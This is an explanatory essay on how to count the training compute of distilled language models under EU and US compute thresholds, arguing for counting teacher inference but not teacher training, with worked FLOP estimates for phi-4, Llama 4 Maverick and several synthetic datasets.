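# Counting only data-generation compute toward a distilled model's total

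## Distillation, synthetic data and training compute

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Companies use it mostly to make small models that are cheap to run and can do much of what a large model can.

Distillation also makes training compute harder to count. European and American rules use this measure, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify powerful models. A student model gets part of its ability from operations run on a different model, the teacher, and it is not obvious how many of those should count toward the student's total. One convention, the generation-only rule, counts the operations that trained the student plus those the teacher used to produce the student's data, but leaves out those used to train the teacher.

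The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. It measures a total amount, but people easily confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the scale in *Training Compute Thresholds* with the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can reach 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The largest training runs use thousands of chips for months and exceed 10^25 FLOP.

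### Learning from text and learning from logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one. In ordinary training, the model processes existing text, and at each position the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

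Training on logits changes the target. Take a sentence that begins "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary training tells the model that the next token is "Canberra" and that every other token is equally wrong. A teacher might put 90 per cent on "Canberra", 6 per cent on "Sydney" and almost nothing on "banana", and the student learns to reproduce the whole spread. In the notation of Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, slightly simplified, the student's error at one position is

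−Σ p(a) × log q(a),

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, q(a) is the student's probability for that token and p(a) is the teacher's. Ordinary training has the same formula with p(a) set to 1 for the token that really followed and 0 for all the others. One explanation for why this helps is that the teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers carry information of their own, though, as Busbridge and colleagues note, researchers have not agreed on why distillation works.

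The teacher can score each position in a human-written text without generating any text itself, and the student then trains on the same text with those scores. Busbridge and colleagues ran their experiments this way on a public collection of English web pages.

In the other, simpler form, the teacher generates text in response to prompts, and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. This text is a type of synthetic data, which is training data that a model generated. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the older, logit-based technique to Google researchers who in 2015 had image and speech recognition in mind, and says that distillation is now commonly used to produce training text.

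Distillation from logits usually requires the teacher's weights or its owner's cooperation, while distillation from text requires only an account with the company that sells access to the teacher. Much distillation still happens within one company. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner points out. But she also cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models to distillation attempts by three Chinese firms. In such a case, the student's developer knows how much text it collected but may know very little about the model that generated it.

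Writers use "distillation" differently, and the difference will matter for legal texts. Some reserve the word for training on logits and call teacher-written text "synthetic data". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, makes this distinction in an article written jointly with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Toner's definition covers both kinds of training. This wider definition is more useful for counting compute because both require running the teacher.

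### How to estimate the operations

Running a model over tokens to get outputs is a forward pass. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The two together come to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, that gives

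- forward passes only: about 2 × N × D
- training: about 6 × N × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A teacher with 100 billion parameters that generates 10 billion tokens would use 2 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the forward passes. Training the teacher on those tokens would take three times as much compute.

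N must count only active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. In a dense model, that is all of them. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, so a model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, needs about as much compute per token as a dense model with 20 billion.

These formulas are rough but work well for large models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the training formula against Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Most of the compute it omits is for attention, which relates each token to the others in the text and takes more compute as the text gets longer.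 For small models reading long texts, the omission is large enough that Busbridge and colleagues multiplied 2N by a correction factor, which falls towards one as the model grows.

Compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at half of peak speed. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Since the legal thresholds are a factor of ten or a hundred apart, an error of that size matters only for a model close to one of them. The choice of which operations to count can change the total much more.

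### Three costs behind a distilled model

Producing a distilled model takes three separate computations: training the teacher, running the teacher to generate text or logits, and training the student on the result. In the table, N_T and N_S are the numbers of active parameters in the teacher and student, D_T and D_S are the numbers of tokens each was trained on, and D_G is the number of tokens the teacher processed to produce the student's data.

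| Cost | Approximate FLOP | How often it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher training compute | 6 × N_T × D_T | once per teacher |
| Generation compute | 2 × N_T × D_G | once per dataset |
| Student training compute | 6 × N_S × D_S | once per student |

The total for a model trained only on human-written text includes just the student training compute, because no model ran to produce the text and human writing effort isn't counted in FLOP. If a teacher model scores that text so that a student can train on the teacher's logits, the compute used for scoring counts as generation compute.

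When the student trains on logits, D_G and D_S are normally equal, because the teacher scores each token the student trains on. They can differ when the student trains on text the teacher generates. A developer may keep only the best tenth of that text, which makes D_G larger than the dataset, or may train the student on the same text several times, which raises D_S without adding teacher compute.

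Much of the later disagreement concerns the last column of the table. A company trains a teacher once and may then use it for many students and for paying customers, so it is hard to say what share of the teacher's training compute should count toward any one student. Generation compute is used to produce a particular dataset, although a developer can store the text or logits and reuse those too.

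Busbridge and colleagues use essentially this sum in their compute formula, but they can include or exclude each of the teacher's two terms, training and logit production, because the right accounting depends on the developer's situation. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses anyway, they exclude its training compute and count the compute used to produce its logits. This is effectively the generation-only rule, though they use it to plan a budget rather than for legal purposes. If the teacher still needs training and will serve only one student, they include both terms.

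Training the teacher, generating its logits and training the student can each use too much compute to ignore. Busbridge and colleagues calculated how to divide a compute budget among all three to get the best student of a given size. For students under about 3 billion parameters and budgets of 10^21 FLOP or less, teacher training takes most of the compute. For the same small students and budgets above 10^25 FLOP, student training and the teacher's logits take about equal shares, and teacher training takes much less. For students above 10 billion parameters at the higher budgets, the three shares are roughly equal. The balance therefore varies greatly with student size and budget, although the high-budget figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 12.6 billion parameters.

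Few figures from real models are available. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Training the teacher can take far more compute than generating the data and training the distilled model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher.

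### Why laws count operations at all

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models before their public release needs a way to identify which models are likely to be dangerous. Testing every model would be slow and expensive, and can't begin until a model exists. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, because chips cost so much that they plan large runs carefully, and they know the total before release.

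Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. Heim and Koessler note that a company renting out chips can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Compute is also loosely related to capability. Studies of scaling laws have found that models with more training compute predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to do better on other tasks. Lawmakers also have a financial reason to like a high threshold, since it spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips alone cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 rates.

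Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, since compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with harm. They want it used as an initial filter to decide which models get a closer look. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives ease of use as the main reason laws rely on training compute.

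Three compute thresholds come up again and again:

- **10^23 FLOP.** Above this, the Commission's guidelines take a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, to be "general-purpose", which brings basic duties such as documentation.
- **10^25 FLOP.** Above this, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks.
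- **10^26 FLOP.** A US executive order of 2023, now defunct, required developers to report models above this line to the government, and later American statutes took up the figure.

Distillation can weaken the link between compute and capability, because a student with a strong teacher can reach a given level with fewer operations of its own. This complicates Heim and Koessler's argument that cutting compute makes a model worse, so a developer cannot easily evade a threshold. The problem hardly mattered when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, because pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, and almost any way of counting gave the same result.

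The total for the same distilled model can vary widely depending on which compute is counted. Suppose that a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, itself trained on 20 trillion tokens, had supplied logits for all 3.3 trillion tokens used to train the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model. Student training alone takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every threshold on the list. Adding generation compute brings the total to 7.4 × 10^23. Adding the teacher's training as well brings it to about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk.

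## What the generation-only rule counts, with worked numbers

Under the generation-only rule, a distilled model's total has two terms, one for training the student and one for running the teacher:

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_G

As in the earlier compute table, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. D_G is the number of tokens the teacher processes to make the student's data, including tokens in samples that the developer later throws away.

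Dividing generation compute by student training compute shows how much the teacher adds:

ratio = (N_T × D_G) / (3 × N_S × D_S)

When the student trains once on logits for every token, D_G equals D_S and the ratio simplifies to N_T / (3 × N_S). Running the teacher then takes more compute than training the student if the teacher is more than three times as large. When the student trains on text, the teacher often processes far fewer tokens than the student, so running the teacher can take less compute than training the student even if the teacher is much larger.

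The ratio of generation compute to teacher training compute, which the rule omits, is D_G / (3 × D_T). The two are equal only if the teacher processes three times as many tokens for the student as it was trained on. That would be unusual for a single student, so the rule nearly always omits the larger of the two.

A teacher model uses about the same number of operations to generate a token as to score one. Generating is slower because the teacher has to finish each token before it starts the next, whereas it can score a whole page at once. An estimate of generation compute from chip-hours should therefore assume a lower share of peak speed when the teacher generates text than when it computes logits for existing text.

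If a student has several teachers, each adds a term to the formula. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a training dataset made with 17 different models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. An outsider could write the formula for a student trained on that dataset but could not fill in all of its terms.

### One teacher and two kinds of distillation

Suppose a developer has trained a teacher with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold for systemic risk. The developer now wants to train a student with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

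In Case A, the student learns from text. The teacher generates 40 billion tokens, and the developer keeps one sample in four. The 10 billion tokens kept go into the student's training data alongside human-written text. Generation compute includes the discarded samples, so it is 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^10 = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That adds about 5 per cent to the student's own training compute.

In Case B, the student learns from the teacher's logits. The teacher scores all 5 trillion tokens of the student's data, which takes 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6.7 times the compute used to train the student.

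| | Case A: text | Case B: logits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the teacher processes | 40 billion | 5 trillion |
| Student training compute | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Generation compute | 1.6 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Ratio | 0.05 | 6.7 |
| Total under the generation-only rule | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Total if teacher training also counted | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Generation compute can thus be a negligible share of the total or most of it, depending largely on the form of distillation. With this teacher and student, generation takes as much compute as training the student when the teacher processes 750 billion tokens, 15 per cent of the number the student trains on. The experiments of Busbridge and colleagues match Case B, while the small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on text from its R1 reasoning model are closer to Case A.

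Both totals stay below 10^25, although the teacher's training compute alone exceeds it. A small student can still cross that line under this rule. If the developer in Case B trained the same student on 22 trillion tokens with teacher logits for each, the total would reach 10^25, with only about 1.3 × 10^24 coming from the student's own training.

### Checking the estimate for phi-4

Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, but it doesn't show a calculation. The main inputs are available, so we can work out what the estimate implies.

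*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports that phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of which is 2.1 × 10^23. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, the teacher, but Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates it at around 200 billion parameters. If all of them are active, generating each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, so a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute would be enough to generate about 525 billion tokens.

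The technical report gives two figures for the amount of synthetic data. The text describes 50 types of synthetic dataset totalling about 400 billion tokens. The breakdown of the final data mixture lists 290 billion tokens of synthetic data and another 290 billion of web pages rewritten by a model, or 580 billion together. If GPT-4o processed one token for every token that ended up in the dataset, these totals would put generation at 19 and 28 per cent of pre-training compute, so Epoch AI's figure of a quarter is about right.

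It almost certainly processed more. Abdin and colleagues describe multi-step workflows in which a model turned a passage from a web page or book into an exercise or discussion, then criticised and improved its own response. For some questions they generated several independent answers and took the most common one, discarding questions on which the answers all agreed or were entirely inconsistent. For one type of coding data, a model wrote instructions to fit existing code, and they kept only the pairs where code regenerated from the instructions closely matched the original. The passages, criticisms, first drafts and rejected answers all passed through a model.

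If the teacher processed 3.6 tokens for each of the final 580 billion, generation compute would equal pre-training compute. The teacher in Case A exceeded that ratio, writing four tokens for each one kept. Generation compute could also be lower than estimated, mainly because GPT-4o may be a mixture-of-experts model. Its active parameters could then be well below 200 billion, and generation compute would fall in proportion. A quarter of pre-training compute therefore seems a reasonable central guess, but I would not be surprised if the true figure were several times higher.

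Phi-4 still falls well below the European threshold for systemic risk. Using Epoch AI's estimate, its total under the generation-only rule is about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. A later training stage of 250 billion tokens, which taught the model to handle longer texts, adds just 2 × 10^22 FLOP. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a rough figure inferred from benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's own checks, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

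### Llama 4 Maverick and shared forward passes

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a much larger version of Case B and exposes a gap in the rule. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick has 17 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, and its teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* reproduces Meta's figure of about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick's pre-training.

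Training Maverick on those tokens takes 6 × 1.7 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If Behemoth scored every token once, generation compute was 2 × 2.88 × 10^11 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 5.6 times Maverick's training compute. The upper bound for Maverick's pre-training under the generation-only rule is therefore about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This total is above the European threshold for systemic risk, while Maverick's own training compute is less than a quarter of that threshold.

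Whether the upper bound is the right total depends on how Meta produced the logits. In what Meta calls codistillation, it trained Maverick on logits from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. Training on a token begins with a forward pass, which yields logits for that token. Meta used those logits as targets for Maverick, so it did not have to run Behemoth again for most of Maverick's data. It ran separate forward passes only for new data added to Maverick's training.

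The shared forward passes are part of the teacher's training, which the rule excludes, but they also produced the logits the student learned from, which the rule includes. Meta says the shared passes covered the majority of the student's data, so the separate passes covered less than half, or under 11 trillion tokens. If only the separate passes count, they add at most 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Maverick's total stays below 8.6 × 10^24. That is under the European threshold, but counting the shared passes as well would put the total over it.

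I think the shared passes should count, because otherwise the total depends on the order in which a company does its work. If Meta had finished Behemoth first and then scored the same 22 trillion tokens, Maverick would have received logits from a fully trained teacher, which are probably better, and nobody would dispute that all the passes were generation compute. A developer should not be able to lower a student's total by training it at the same time as its teacher. Counting the shared passes puts the same operations in both models' totals, which would be a problem when adding up a company's compute, but thresholds apply to one model at a time. Only the forward pass is shared, so two of the six operations per parameter per token would count toward the student, and the four in the backward pass would count only toward the teacher.

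Published chip-hours don't resolve the matter. Stanford CRFM reproduces Meta's figure of 2.38 million H100 hours for Maverick. Meta reports a speed of 390 trillion operations per second per chip for Behemoth's pre-training, and at that speed Maverick's hours come to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is consistent with the estimate for the student's own training, given how rough both methods are. Scoring all 22 trillion tokens with Behemoth would have taken about 9 million more hours, which exceeds what Meta reports for Maverick and Llama 4 Scout together, so the hours evidently leave out most or all of the teacher's work. Meta has not published a FLOP total for either model, and an outsider relying on the hours would get a number close to the student's training compute alone.

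### Discarded samples, long prompts and stored logits

Discarded samples count because the student benefits from them. The best of ten answers is better than a typical answer only because the teacher also wrote the other nine. In Case A, with the dataset size unchanged, keeping one sample in ten instead of one in four would raise generation compute from 5 to 13 per cent of the student's training compute. Keeping one in a hundred would raise it to 133 per cent.

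Erben and colleagues see this as a reason not to count synthetic data at all. A developer might keep the best of 10 responses or the best of 100, so there is no consistent relation between a training example and the compute used to produce it. The objection is strong for anyone who has only the finished dataset, but a developer who ran the teacher can add up the tokens it processed and doesn't need a compute figure for each example. The European Commission's guidelines have their own wording on discarded samples.

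Without a limit, every abandoned experiment would end up in some model's total. A sensible limit is to count the samples from which the developer selected the student's data and leave out trial datasets that contributed nothing to it. Erben and colleagues would similarly exclude failed training experiments, which they consider general research rather than part of a particular model.

Generation compute also includes processing the prompts, which takes roughly the same 2 FLOP per parameter per token as writing the samples. Suppose that in Case A each sample is 500 tokens long and responds to a passage of 2,000 tokens. The teacher then processes five times as many tokens as it writes, and generation compute rises from 5 to 27 per cent of the student's training compute. If the teacher reads each passage once and the developer stores the intermediate results and reuses them for all four samples,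 the figure falls to 11 per cent. Very long prompts take more compute than this, since the formula leaves out attention. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if sequences above 100,000 tokens become the norm in training, and the same caution applies to a teacher that reads whole books.

The rule also counts the compute used to generate text that the student is not trained on. For example, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before a short answer, and a developer may train the student on the answer alone. The working still counts because the teacher needed it to produce the answer.

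The compute used to produce stored logits counts once, however often the student trains on them. If the data in Case B consisted of 1.25 trillion unique tokens that the student saw four times, the teacher would need to score only 1.25 trillion tokens. Generation compute would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.7 times the student's training compute instead of 6.7 times. D_S already includes the student's repeated passes.

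The teacher's compute for stored text also counts only once, however many times the student trains on that text. Phi-4's pre-training went through the synthetic data 13.8 times on average and through the rewritten web pages 5.2 times, so 580 billion unique tokens supplied about 5.5 trillion of the 10 trillion it trained on. Mistakenly counting the teacher's compute for all 5.5 trillion would give 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.6 times phi-4's pre-training compute instead of about a quarter of it.

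Storing logits is less practical than storing text. The vocabulary of phi-4 has about 100,000 tokens, so a full set of scores at two bytes each takes up 200 kilobytes per position, or a million terabytes for 5 trillion tokens. A developer can instead keep only the highest scores at each position, or run the teacher again each time the text is repeated. Those extra teacher runs count toward the total, even though stored logits would have taught the student the same things. Two identical students can therefore have different totals. This is a little awkward, but the alternative is to count operations the developer might have run instead of those it did run.

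### Graders, filters and a model's own output

Many models in a training pipeline produce no text that the student trains on. For phi-4, small classifiers trained on about a million judgements by a language model selected the best web pages. Meta used Llama models as judges to identify examples that were too easy in one Llama 4 fine-tuning dataset, and removed more than half of the dataset as a result.

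The definition of generation compute gives a workable test, which is whether the student trains on the model's output. The operations of a filter that selects human-written pages for the data therefore don't count. Neither do those of a judge that only chooses among the teacher's samples, although generating the samples does count. Excluding the judge makes little difference in Case A. If the teacher also judged all 40 billion tokens it wrote, reading them would take another 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and counting that would bring the addition to about 11 per cent.

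Filtering human-written text can take far more compute. If the same teacher read all 5 trillion tokens of the student's data just to grade them, it would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as in Case B. The forward passes could even be identical, but the rule would count them if the developer saved the logits for training and ignore them if it saved only a grade. Good filtering also makes models better, so it is hard to defend this distinction by saying that only training on the logits helps the student. The justification is practical, since nearly every large dataset has gone through some kind of automatic filter, often one that somebody else ran years earlier.

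A grader passes the test when the student learns from its scores. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and a training program strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well. If another model supplies the scores, they serve as a training target much as logits do, so its forward passes should count. Erben and colleagues reach the same result for preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. When such a model is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change, they count its forward passes but not its training.

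Judging responses can take very little compute. In one of phi-4's last training stages, GPT-4o judged which of two responses was better for about 850,000 pairs. Even at a generous 2,000 tokens per pair, this took less than a thousandth of the pre-training compute. But Epoch AI points out that laboratories may generate millions of responses to build and use reward models, and that models now also write entire practice environments. For Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, models wrote tasks, tool descriptions and grading criteria. Under the generation-only rule, writing the tasks and tool descriptions counts because the student reads them, while writing grading criteria that only a grader sees is closer to filtering.

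When a model generates its own training data, it is both teacher and student, so N_T equals N_S and the ratio becomes D_G / (3 × D_S). If the model trains once on everything it generates, generation takes one third as much compute as training. If it keeps one sample in four and trains once on those, generation takes four thirds as much. Leaving out teacher training makes no difference here, because the teacher's earlier training is also the student's and is already counted in the total.

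Data generation's share of compute can be much higher when a model searches before it settles on an output. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, examined many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10^11. Counting only the training steps would miss more than 99 per cent of the operations. They include the search in the model's total because it depended on what the program had learned so far and would have been much less useful to another model.

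When the teacher is an earlier version of the same model, the total depends on whether the student inherits its parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and uses it to generate new data. If the developer continues training the same parameters on that data, the original 3 × 10^23 FLOP remains in the total. If the developer instead uses the data to train a successor of the same size from scratch, the successor's total includes the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the earlier model.

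## The case for counting the teacher's inference and not its training

The main argument for the generation-only rule is that a student's total should contain only the operations that making the student added, which are its own training and the teacher's forward passes. If a developer decides not to train a student, nobody runs the teacher over the student's data. The teacher's training, however, takes the same number of operations whether the teacher supplies one student, fifty or none. Most owners would have trained the teacher anyway, because it also serves customers.

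Generation compute also reflects how much a student used its teacher. In Case A, the student trained on 5 trillion tokens, 10 billion of them written by the teacher, and the rule adds 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to its total. If the student had used a thousandth of that teacher text, the rule would add a thousandth as much. If the teacher's training counted in full, any student that trained on the teacher's text, however little, would get an extra 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the European threshold for systemic risk.

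A regulator could instead divide the teacher's training compute among its students, but then a student's total would depend on what the company does later. Suppose the teacher in Case B has three students like the one described. Each is assigned 8 × 10^24 FLOP of the teacher's training, for a total of 1.03 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. If the company then trains a fourth, each share falls to 6 × 10^24 and the first student's total drops to 8.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, although that student hasn't changed. Under the generation-only rule, a student's total is final once its training ends.

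The causal argument does not justify leaving out the teacher's training when a company trains the teacher for the sake of one student. By the same reasoning, that training should count, and Busbridge and colleagues include it, but the rule still leaves it out. There is a good practical reason for a simple rule, because a company's purpose is hard to establish and it can start selling access to such a teacher a month later. The total will still be too low in these cases.

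Generation can also serve more than one student. The company PleIAs generated a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, called SYNTH, from Wikipedia articles and trained four small models on it. According to *It's All Training* (2026), the smallest has 56 million parameters and trained on 180 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. If a 12-billion-parameter model wrote the whole corpus (PleIAs adapted one of that size to write the questions), the writing took at least 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 30 times as much. The generation-only rule adds that full amount to the total of each of the four students. PleIAs also released the corpus publicly, so another developer can train on it without causing any new generation, yet the rule adds the same 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to that student's total. For stored text, the causal argument therefore covers only the first student.

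### Frozen teachers in the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues apply the same rule to frozen teachers and frozen preference models. If the model only runs inference, they write, "only that inference compute should count". But they would count the training and inference of both networks in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fake examples, the other learns to detect them, and each improves because the other does.

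Llama 4 Behemoth falls between these cases because it was still training when it supplied logits to Maverick. But Meta describes logits flowing only from Behemoth to Maverick. If Behemoth learned nothing from Maverick, the reason for counting both networks' training doesn't apply, and treating Behemoth as a frozen teacher seems right.

Erben and colleagues apply their rule for frozen models to Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. In a late stage of its training, a frozen copy of the model scored pairs of responses, and the copy in training used those scores while learning to prefer the better response in each pair. They count six operations per parameter per token for the copy in training and two for the frozen copy. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around five orders of magnitude less than the original model's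 training. This supports counting only generation compute for logits, but not for text, since they would exclude the compute behind reusable synthetic text entirely.

They exclude the teacher's training because nobody can say how much of it contributed to the student. They argue that even if every company disclosed the training compute of every auxiliary model, it would still be very hard to tell how that compute affected the quality of the data. Even if researchers had measured how much a particular teacher improved a student, there would be no reliable way to convert the improvement into a number of operations.

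Later experiments support them. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had models of different sizes rewrite web pages as maths problems and then trained identical students, with 1.2 billion parameters each, on half rewritten and half original text. They averaged the students' scores over 12 benchmarks:

| Size of the rewriting model | Student's average score |
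|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 |

Beyond 1 billion parameters, a larger teacher gave no benefit. The result was similar for students with up to 6.2 billion parameters, although a 4-billion-parameter teacher beat the smaller ones on a more complex rewriting task. Rewriting is an easy test for a small teacher because the source page supplies the facts. A student that learns mathematical reasoning from a teacher's own solutions probably depends much more on how good the teacher is.

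But the same table is also evidence against including generation compute. A teacher with 27 billion parameters uses 27 times as many operations per token as one with 1 billion, so the rule would give the larger teacher's student a much higher total for slightly worse results. If the teacher's training compute is excluded because it isn't reliably linked to data quality, that is also a reason to exclude its inference compute. The case for treating them differently therefore has to rest on causation and ease of measurement.

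### What a developer has to log

The rule adds one term to a calculation that developers already make. For each teacher, the developer needs the number of active parameters and the number of input and output tokens. A company that runs its own teacher knows the parameter count and can log the tokens automatically. If it pays for access to someone else's teacher, it is normally billed by the tokens it sends and receives.

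The log has to include discarded samples. Two developers may publish datasets of the same size, but if one kept one sample in four and the other kept one in a hundred, the second generated 25 times as many tokens.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives an example of such a log for two datasets of paired responses, in which a model's votes decided which response in each pair was better. The itemised costs match the list prices of Llama 3.1 8B for generating the responses and Qwen3 32B for judging them, so we can calculate the operations for each stage.

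| | Helpfulness data | Summarisation data |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read and written in generation | 297 million | 220 million |
| Tokens read and written in judging | 2.27 billion | 4.81 billion |
| Generation FLOP | 4.8 × 10^18 | 3.5 × 10^18 |
| Judging FLOP | 1.5 × 10^20 | 3.1 × 10^20 |

A student trained on these pairs learns from the votes, so the rule counts the compute used for judging. A developer who logged only the compute of the model that wrote the responses would report 3 per cent of the true figure for the first dataset and about 1 per cent for the second. Reading prompts also adds compute, and the model read more than 11 tokens for each one it wrote when generating the helpfulness data.

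Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track minor operations in detail if together they take less than 20 per cent of total training compute. Case A would qualify at 5 per cent of the student's own training, but the variant with long prompts, at 27 per cent, would not. A developer would need at least a rough count to know whether it falls below the threshold.

### Chip-hours and tokens give different answers for generation

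When one company owns both teacher and student, a regulator could ask for two estimates of generation compute, one from tokens and one from chip-hours, and see whether they agree. Erben and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates for training and taking their geometric mean. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, which suggests that the check would work well. But all 23 estimates behind those figures are for training models, not for generating data.

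The difficulty is knowing what share of their peak speed the chips reach. Erben and colleagues report that chips typically reach 20 to 60 per cent in training. The share is lower in generation and depends on the set-up. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) models the trade-off between the cost and speed of generating text, which requires accounting for memory speed, network speed and delays as well as arithmetic.

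Niklaus and colleagues list the chip-hours and output tokens for four synthetic datasets, so we can calculate the share of peak speed that each one reached. The calculation below uses a peak of 10^15 operations per second for an H100 and counts only the tokens the teacher generated. For SYNTH we again assume 12 billion parameters, and for Mixtral 8x7B about 13 billion active parameters.

| Dataset | Teacher | Tokens written | H100 hours | FLOP from tokens | Implied share of peak |
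|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | 14,700 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3% |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | 352,000 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 4% |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned model | 80 billion | 4,000 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 13% |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | 6.5 × 10^20 | under 2% |

If a regulator assumed 40 per cent utilisation, an ordinary figure for training, the estimate from chip-hours would exceed the one from tokens by a factor of three for SYNTH, nine for REWIRE, 13 for FinePhrase and more than 20 for Cosmopedia. Counting prompt tokens would halve these factors if there were as many of them as output tokens, which is plausible for rewriting, but most would still be far larger than 1.4.

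A measured share of peak speed would fix this, but developers usually calculate the share from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations per token. Multiplying that share by the chip-hours gives the token-based estimate again. The two estimates are independent only if the share comes from another source, such as counters on the chips.

Records of chip-hours can also be incomplete. *It's All Training* gives 6,144.6 hours for generating the final SYNTH corpus, about 50 per cent more than the 4,000 that Niklaus and colleagues list. PleIAs left out its calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model. It also did not track what share of peak speed its chips reached on every job and assumed 20 per cent, which gives 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2.3 times the token-based figure. An error of that size would be tolerable for most legal purposes, but it comes from a company that is trying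 to be open about its compute use.

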